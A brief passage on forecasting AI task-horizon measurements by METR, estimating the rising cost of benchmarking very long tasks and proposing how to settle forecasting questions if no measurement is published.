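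Such questions may also become too expensive to settle. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If the current trend continues and horizons reach 270 hours in November 2027, 50 tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours and cost more than $8 million at the same rate. Anyone writing a question about that month should therefore specify how to settle it if METR publishes no measurement. The question could be settled using the last published horizon if that is less than three months old, and otherwise be void.
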